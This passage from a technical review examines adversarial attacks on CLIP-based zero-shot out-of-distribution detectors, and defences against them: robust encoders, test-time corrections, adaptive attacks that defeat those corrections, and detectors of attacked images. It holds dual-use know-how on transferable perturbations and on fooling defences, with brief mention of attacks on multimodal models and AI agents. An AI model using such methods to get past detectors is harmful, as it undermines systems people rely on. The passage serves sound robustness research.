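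A stricter threshold would therefore stop many of the transferred distal images, but it would also reject many real photographs. It would be almost useless against the white-box versions, which scored higher than nearly every real photograph.

### Conditions the tests leave out

These are the only published transfer results on OOD scores that use CLIP, and they cover a narrow range of conditions. The budget of 16/255 is large. The CLIP models all date from 2021 to 2023, and the tests did not include SigLIP2 or PE-Core. The altered images also went directly into the model as digital files. Printing and photographing an image, or compressing it heavily, could destroy part of the perturbation.

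Every target used its encoder without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights, which could make a perturbation computed on the public version less effective. Inkawhich and colleagues note that in 2022 Ban and Dong designed perturbations to survive fine-tuning, but their attacker knows which public model the target started from. *Bridging the Task Gap* (2025), which studies transfer between CLIP and versions adapted to specific tasks, still calls the subject underexplored.

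### Newer attacks on CLIP encoders

Later attacks transfer more widely, but they were tested on other tasks. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) computed a single perturbation that works on many images, so an attacker can prepare it once and add it to any image. Its objective is almost the same as in Inkawhich and colleagues' attack, but averaged over many ImageNet images.

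The method draws its source models from a collection of up to 64 CLIP encoders. At each step it favours encoders that the current perturbation fools least and encoders it has rarely used. With a collection of 16, using one encoder per step worked about as well as using all 16, and took 0.3 days on a GPU instead of 8.

Huang and colleagues tested the perturbations at 12/255 on nine encoders outside the collection, including five from OpenAI and one SigLIP model. They measured success as the share of the original accuracy that an attack removes, so a drop from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. Average success over eight classification datasets was 48.4% with one source model, 69.2% with a collection of 16 and 75.6% with 64. Success on ImageNet alone was 63.4% with the largest collection. They also tested image-text retrieval, captioning and visual question answering, but not OOD detection.

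It's hard to predict what these perturbations would do to an MCM score. They may make the detector reject many ID images, but Huang and colleagues found that CLIP encoders associate some of the patterns with unrelated concepts, such as cheese. If the list of classes contained cheese dishes, adding such a pattern might raise the score. Their targeted version moves any image towards a text the attacker chooses. Using a listed class name as the text could test whether one pattern can make many OOD images pass.

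Other recent attacks leave the same gap:

- *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) uses a public CLIP model to attack ordinary image classifiers without access to them or their training data. The share of images given the attacker's chosen label reached between 85.1% and 99.4%, depending on the dataset.
- *ADVEDM* (2025) made images at 16/255 on three CLIP models and a SigLIP model, then showed them to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. Success fell by about 20% for one attack and 30% for another, compared with tests where the attacker knew part of the target.
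- *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026), from November, tested image-text retrieval with two CLIP models and two other image-text models, ALBEF and TCL. Average success on models the attacker hadn't used ranged from 47.48% to 71.05%, depending on the source.

### Why perturbations transfer

Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that the models' features are partly aligned, meaning that separately trained encoders respond to similar patterns in an image. They were surprised that attacks transferred from CLIP to DINOv2 and SWAG, and left the explanation to future work.

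A simple calculation shows why partial agreement could be enough. Suppose every pixel value matters equally to the target, and the source model gives the right direction of change for a share *q* of them. The right changes help and the wrong ones cancel them, so

$$\text{effect on the target} \approx (2q-1) \times \text{white-box effect}$$

If the source model gives the right direction of change for 55% of the values, the attack keeps 10% of its white-box effect. That is still about 40 times the typical effect of random noise on an image with 150,528 values. Using several source models should help because changes that work on all of them add up, while changes that work on only one tend to cancel. The formula treats the model as linear, so it's only a rough guide to an attack with many steps.

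The patterns Huang and colleagues found fit this explanation. Many resemble buildings mixed with bits of text. As the number of source models grows, the attack becomes more successful and the patterns become clearer to people. Encoders trained on satellite images produced patterns that look like satellite images. The perturbations therefore seem to contain features that encoders learn from their training images, rather than quirks of one set of weights.

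Attacks can transfer between models trained on different data. ViT-H/14 was trained on LAION's collection, but attack images made with it transferred almost as well to OpenAI's ViT-L/14 as to LAION's, with FNR95 of 96.0% and 97.0% on Oxford Pets. Transfer to the two ViT-B/32 models was weaker, at 79.4% and 81.4%. These models have patches more than twice as wide as ViT-H/14's and are also much smaller, so the results don't separate the effect of patch width from that of model size. Huang and colleagues found that attacks computed on ViTs transfer to convolutional CLIP models, but attacks computed on convolutional models work poorly on ViTs.

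Other results suggest that the shared part is limited. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) reports that ALIGN, a Google model trained on images and text, can still recognise some images altered to fool CLIP. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) tests an attack on AI agents with a price limit, and reports a success rate of 82% on CLIP ViT-L/14, 52% on the related EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. The researchers call this test preliminary and think the attack partly exploits the geometry of CLIP's own feature space. If that also holds for attacks on OOD scores, a detector built on SigLIP would be harder to attack with images made using only CLIP, but an attacker could also use SigLIP to make the images, as the ADVEDM researchers did.

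## Which defences work, and have they been tested on these detectors?

Several defences make CLIP much harder to fool, but nearly all the evidence comes from measuring how often CLIP still labels attacked images correctly. It seems that no one has published a test of how well MCM or NegLabel separates ID images from OOD images under attack when any defence is used.

A detector can wrongly reject an ID image even when the model still labels it correctly. In the earlier example with 100 classes, suppose an attack lowers an ID image's best cosine from 0.30 to 0.25 and leaves the others at 0.20. The label stays the same, but the MCM score falls from 0.01104 to 0.01051. With a threshold of 0.0107, the detector would now reject the image.

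### Encoders trained to withstand attacks

Adversarial training builds the attack into the training procedure. Each step first attacks the current model and then adjusts its weights to do better on the attacked images. With θ for the encoder's weights and *L* for the training loss, the aim is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; L(x+\delta;\, \theta)$$

The simplest version, with ordinary class labels, damages CLIP. Xu and Sun, in a survey of such defences, describe an experiment where it made CLIP more robust on ImageNet but ruined its accuracy on 15 other datasets. TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues published in 2022, therefore keeps the text features in the loss. Ma, Cheng and colleagues, in *TIMA*, describe that loss, which for one image with the right class *y* is

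$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(v(x+\delta),\,t_y)/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\cos(v(x+\delta),\,t_k)/\tau}}$$

The fraction is the softmax from MCM's formula, taken for the right class.

FARE, the method introduced in *Robust CLIP* (2024), needs neither labels nor class names. It trains the encoder *f* to give an attacked image the feature that the original encoder *f*₀ gave the clean one:

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \lVert f(x+\delta) - f_0(x) \rVert^2$$

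The attack used in FARE's training has almost the same aim as the attack Inkawhich and colleagues used to make MCM reject ID images, which moves the feature away from its starting point. Any protection FARE gives should therefore extend to every score computed from the feature. However, if each pair of class names in the 100-class example has a cosine of 0.7, turning the feature by only about four degrees in the worst direction takes the OOD image past the threshold. FARE does not guarantee that features stay within any such limit.

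TeCoA and FARE both fine-tune an existing CLIP model. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead built Delta-CLIP using adversarial training from the start. They attacked web images so that the images no longer matched their captions, and trained the image encoder to restore the match. The first of three training stages used about 5.1 billion samples, and the whole training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

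The table gives their clean classification accuracy, followed by their accuracy under attack, in percent. The attack had a budget of 4/255 and full access to the encoder.

| Encoder | ImageNet-1K | Stanford Cars | Oxford Pets | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 76.6 / 0 | 79.4 / 0 | 93.6 / 0 | 74.4 / 0 |
| TeCoA | 74.9 / 42.5 | 37.8 / 8.5 | 76.1 / 55.2 | 48.8 / 18.0 |
| FARE | 70.8 / 35.4 | 63.8 / 12.7 | 87.1 / 50.8 | 55.2 / 16.3 |
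| Delta-CLIP | 74.8 / 60.0 | 91.7 / 88.0 | 92.1 / 78.6 | 78.1 / 43.8 |

TeCoA and FARE reduce clean accuracy only slightly on ImageNet, whose images they used for fine-tuning, but much more on other datasets. TeCoA loses more than half of CLIP's accuracy on cars. Delta-CLIP keeps its clean accuracy on all four datasets and is by far the most robust. It is also a larger model (ViT-H/14) trained on different data, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain comes from starting adversarial training earlier. It does badly on EuroSAT's satellite images, with an accuracy of 37.8% on clean images and 5.0% under attack, while OpenAI's model has a clean accuracy of 61.4%.

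Better fine-tuning can also narrow the gap. Ma and colleagues' method, TIMA, adjusts the text features as well as the image encoder. It moves the text features of different class names further apart while trying to preserve CLIP's predictions on clean images. After fine-tuning on Tiny-ImageNet, TIMA's average accuracy was higher than TeCoA's by 4.69 percentage points under attacks of size 1/255, 13.30 under attacks of size 8/255 and 5.50 on clean images. Moving the text features changes every cosine in MCM's score, so a user would at least have to set the threshold again.

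#### Does MCM keep its clean AUROC?

Nobody seems to have published MCM's AUROC with a robust encoder, even on clean images. Delta-CLIP's accuracy is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well MCM would work with that encoder. Accuracy depends only on which class scores highest for each image, while MCM compares images by how far the best cosine is above the others. Changing the encoder can alter those gaps a great deal. On MNIST, for example, MCM did far worse with SigLIP2 than with CLIP.

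*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) found that adversarial fine-tuning reduces the encoder's response to small random noise by orders of magnitude, and argues that this also makes the encoder less able to capture fine differences between images. If the gaps between each image's similarities to the class labels all shrank by the same factor, MCM would rank images almost exactly as before. If they shrank more for ID images than for OOD images, AUROC would fall.

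TeCoA may also make CLIP's softmax a worse OOD score, because its loss is a form of cross-entropy. Ming and colleagues argue that cross-entropy is what makes the softmax a poor OOD score in conventional classifiers.

The versions of TeCoA and FARE that Wang and colleagues tested were also trained on ImageNet images. MCM would therefore not be strictly zero-shot if it used these encoders with the ImageNet classes as the ID list. Delta-CLIP avoids this problem because it learns only from web images and captions, which makes it the most promising encoder for a first test with MCM.

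### Correcting images at test time

A cheaper kind of defence leaves CLIP's weights alone and tries to undo the attack on each incoming image. Xing and colleagues call their version a test-time counterattack:

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 to the image and measure how far its feature moves, as a share of the feature's length.
2. If the feature moves by at least 20%, treat the image as clean and classify the noisy version.
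3. If it moves less, compute a new perturbation of up to 4/255 that pushes the feature as far as possible from its current position, then classify the result.

The second step relies on "false stability", the observation that small random noise moved the features of attacked images unusually little.

At an attack budget of 1/255, the counterattack raised CLIP's average accuracy under attack across 16 datasets from 2.70% to 39.17%, while clean accuracy fell from 61.51% to 59.75%. At 4/255, it needed more steps and was less effective, raising accuracy under attack from 0.09% to 20.63% while clean accuracy fell to 55.99%. Clean accuracy fell much further on ImageNet, from 59.69% to 34.00%.

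#### Attacks that move features

Xing and colleagues demonstrated false stability only for attacks on the classification loss. It is not known whether it also holds for attacks that move features, such as those of Inkawhich and colleagues. Xing and colleagues argue that an attack moves the image in the direction to which the encoder is most sensitive, and that random noise has almost no component in that direction. The same reasoning would apply to an attack on features. But random noise has almost no component in any single direction for a clean image either, so the argument doesn't fully explain the effect, and only measurement can show how far it extends.

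Even if the premise holds, the counterattack may be a poor fit for MCM, because it has the same aim as the attack that makes MCM reject ID images. It might help by lowering the score of an attacked OOD image that MCM would accept, but there is no reason to expect it to bring back the feature of an ID image that an attacker has already pushed out of its class. A clean ID image that looks "falsely stable" by accident could also lose its high score.

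Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, try to find the way back. Their method makes five altered copies of the image, one mirrored and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees. Such changes weaken an attack, so the copies' features should all differ from the original feature in a similar direction. With a clean image, the directions should be more scattered. If they agree closely enough, the method moves the feature a long way towards the copies and past them. (The printed formula appears to have the wrong sign, since it would push the feature away from the copies.)

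ATAC raised CLIP's average accuracy on 13 datasets against attacks at 4/255 from 0.11% to 80.94%, and lowered clean accuracy only from 62.57% to 60.20%. Higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones is suspicious. Su and Balogh traced this to the attack, which uses the correct label to push the image's feature away from the correct class, so reversing the push reveals the label.

Su and Balogh confirmed this with an attack that ignores labels and moves the feature as far as possible. On six datasets, ATAC's accuracy was 81.36% under the usual attack and 37.51% under this one. That is still better than undefended CLIP's 10.04%, but the 81.36% depends on the usual kind of attack, which someone targeting an OOD detector has no need to use. They did not run this test on the counterattack of Xing and colleagues.

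### Attackers who know about the defence

Both test-time methods look for a trace that earlier attackers had no reason to hide. An attacker who knows the method can hide it. If *A* measures the attack's success and *D* measures the trace, the attacker can choose the perturbation by solving

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; A(x+\delta) - \beta\, D(x+\delta)$$

where β sets how much hiding matters. Alternatively, the attacker can let the defence act and compute a perturbation that still works afterwards.

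Su and Balogh tested both strategies against both methods at 4/255. Their "avoid" attacks are meant to prevent the correction, and their "lure" attacks trigger it but make it fail. The table gives average accuracy (%) on six datasets.

| Defence | Attacker unaware of it | "Avoid" attack | "Lure" attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterattack | 16.46 | 2.78 | 1.28 |
| ATAC | 76.67 | 24.25 | 7.21 |

ATAC loses more than 90% of its accuracy under attack. The attack takes about 0.65 seconds per image, compared with 0.15 for the counterattack, but the extra time would hardly deter an attacker. Xing and colleagues had described how an informed attacker might defeat their method but reported no results.

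A detector that performs well on clean images can also do much worse under a strong attack. A 2025 study of anomaly detection reports an AUROC of 97.7% on clean images from MVTec, a collection of product photographs with and without defects, but 67.1% under its strongest attack. Testing only on clean images or against a weak attack would have made the detector look much more reliable.

Results for robust encoders are more trustworthy in this respect. The defence is entirely in the encoder's weights, which Wang and colleagues gave to the attacker. They also ran their attack for 100 steps with each of two loss functions, while the usual tests of the counterattack and ATAC use ten steps.

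### Changing the score

Of these researchers, only Fort has measured how a defence affects OOD detection under attack, although not with a zero-shot detector. Fort tried two changes to the Mahalanobis distance in the CIFAR tests with fine-tuned image classifiers.

One change is to average the scores of two different models. The other is the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to the average of all ID images:

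$$\text{RMD}_k(z) = \text{MD}_k(z) - \text{MD}_0(z)$$

Here MD_k is the distance from the feature *z* to class *k*, and MD₀ is the distance to the ID data as a whole. A shift that brings the feature closer to ID images in general lowers both terms, so part of its effect cancels.

The table gives AUROC in percent before and after an attack that changes OOD pixels by at most 1/255.

| Model | Mahalanobis, before | Mahalanobis, after | Relative, before | Relative, after |
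|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 97.72 | 56.14 | 96.92 | 69.82 |
| R50 + ViT-L/32 | 96.95 | 54.94 | 97.09 | 68.53 |
| Average of both | 97.91 | 68.67 | 97.69 | 78.64 |

Each change helps, and combining them helps more. The combination barely reduces performance on clean images, although the system has to run two models. Fort's table lists the loss for the combined version as 9.05 points, but the figures in its columns give 19.05.

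Each attack targeted the modified score, so the attacker knew about the defence. But the attacks were not very thorough and their budget was tiny, so an AUROC of 78.64% is still a serious failure, though better than the alternatives. The relative distance helped much less when the OOD images were photographs of house numbers, raising AUROC under attack only from 34.47% to 43.22%.

Neither change has an obvious equivalent for MCM. At its default temperature, MCM already ranks images by the highest cosine minus the average, which resembles subtracting a background distance, but it is still easy to attack. Averaging MCM scores from several CLIP models would be simple, but Inkawhich and colleagues showed that an attacker can compute one perturbation on several CLIP models together. CEG, which combines level and sharpness with an existing score, has so far been tested only on natural shifts.

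#### Lower resolution

Fort's attack was much weaker when it could change only the small CIFAR images, before they were enlarged. This was also true for the relative distance, whose AUROC under attack was 90.13% when the attack changed the small images and 71.84% when it changed the enlarged ones. On the small images, however, the ordinary distance did slightly better than the relative one.

This is a limit on the attacker more than a defence. It would protect a system that receives small images and enlarges them itself. A system that receives large photographs could shrink them first, but would lose detail that it may need to tell similar classes apart. CIFAR pictures have no such detail to lose, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of losing it.

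#### Detectors trained for robustness

Other researchers have trained OOD detectors specifically to withstand attacks. RODEO uses text-guided image generation to create artificial outliers, then includes them in adversarial training. AROS trains features to return to a stable point after a small disturbance. Both methods aim to keep ID and OOD images apart under attack, but they need training on ID images, so they are not zero-shot, and a new list of classes would require new training. Their results can't replace a test of MCM on a robust encoder.

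### Recognising attacked images

A system could also leave the OOD detector unchanged and add a second detector for attacked images. In 2024, Lorenz and colleagues tested ordinary OOD scores on conventional classifiers and found that the scores often detected attacked images poorly. Two detectors from 2026 use CLIP in other ways and have better reported results.

#### A4D

Krakover and colleagues published A4D in June 2026. It compares an image with ten phrases, such as "An image with corrupted pixels" and "An image with unnatural texture", and combines the ten cosine similarities into one score using weights calculated from 200 clean images from the task. To get the weights, it rescales each similarity to have the same spread across these images, then finds the weighted combination that varies most from image to image. It applies the same weights to new images.

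The table gives A4D's AUROC, in percent, for separating clean from attacked Tiny-ImageNet images. PGD is the standard gradient attack, run here with a budget of 8/255. CW and DeepFool search for a very small change that is just enough to alter the label.

| Classifier under attack | PGD | CW | DeepFool | Average of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | 99.67 | 78.03 | 77.55 | 92.53 |
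| ResNet-34 | 98.01 | 86.27 | 85.64 | 93.32 |
| DeiT-Small | 98.16 | 77.31 | 78.62 | 92.47 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 95.38 | 62.83 | 63.47 | 84.97 |

A4D works best when the perturbation looks like noise. CW and DeepFool produce changes that follow the edges in the picture, which are harder to distinguish from the picture itself. The choice of phrase also matters, since "An image with noise" was useful but "A noisy image" was almost useless against every attack. Krakover and colleagues chose the phrases that performed best on validation images, so A4D is less independent of known attacks than the term "zero-shot" suggests.

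The comparison also included two estimates of image noise and the Mahalanobis distance as detectors, but not MCM or NegLabel. All the attacks targeted the four classifiers, not CLIP or A4D, so these results provide little evidence about attacks meant to fool a CLIP-based system.

#### Response profiles

Vashagh and Razavi-Far published a more elaborate detector in October 2026. It compares the image with 70 general phrases about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants, and summarises the pattern of similarities in 43 numbers, called a response profile. Some of these numbers describe how closely the image matches related phrases, how far the pattern differs from that of clean images, and how much the pattern changes when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or adjusted in contrast. A small neural network, trained on clean and attacked images, turns the profile into a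 score.

When training and testing used the same kind of attack, AUROC ranged from 91.04% to 99.95% across three datasets and three CLIP-type models. When training used only PGD, AUROC on four other attacks was still between 90.13% and 99.81%.

The baselines here also omit MCM and NegLabel, but they include the maximum softmax probability, which has the same form as MCM. This softmax baseline was erratic, but it beat the response profiles on four of the five attacks on Tiny-ImageNet with CLIP ViT-B/16. The response profiles, which are more complex, are therefore more consistent but don't perform better in every case.

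They also tested attacks that took the detector into account. The table gives AUROC in percent for the response profiles and the range of averages for four methods that measure distances or densities in CLIP's feature space.

| Dataset | PGD | CW | Flow | Average | Other four methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.4 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 79.3 | 65.6 to 69.3 |
| STL-10 | 86.0 | 81.4 | 84.1 | 83.8 | 64.8 to 75.2 |

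Flow is an attack that bends the image slightly instead of adding to its pixel values. When the attacker ignored the detector, the AUROC for PGD on CIFAR-10 had been 98.87% with the same type of encoder. The profiles hold up better than the other four methods, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far give few details of how the informed attacks worked. A stronger attack could lower these figures further, as happened with ATAC when the attacker changed strategy.

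#### Use alongside an OOD detector

Both groups attacked images to change their predicted labels. An attacker who wants MCM to accept an OOD image would alter the image differently, and neither group tested its detector on such attacks.

Adaloglou and colleagues' attack, which copies the feature of an ID image, is especially problematic for A4D because, like MCM, A4D uses only the final image feature and could not distinguish a perfect copy from the original. Response profiles have some protection, since two images with the same feature may react differently to a blur or a shift. These stability measurements were also the most useful addition in Vashagh and Razavi-Far's own tests, raising AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 94.69% to 97.78%. They require three extra passes through the encoder, so the full detector takes about 29 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for the softmax score.

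Adding a second detector also causes more false alarms. On CIFAR-10, the response profiles caught 92.85% of PGD images at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones. If MCM also rejects 5% of clean ID images, the combined system rejects between 5% and 10% of them, depending on how many both detectors wrongly flag. If an attacker alters an ID image so that MCM rejects it, the second detector can flag the tampering but can't recover the right label.
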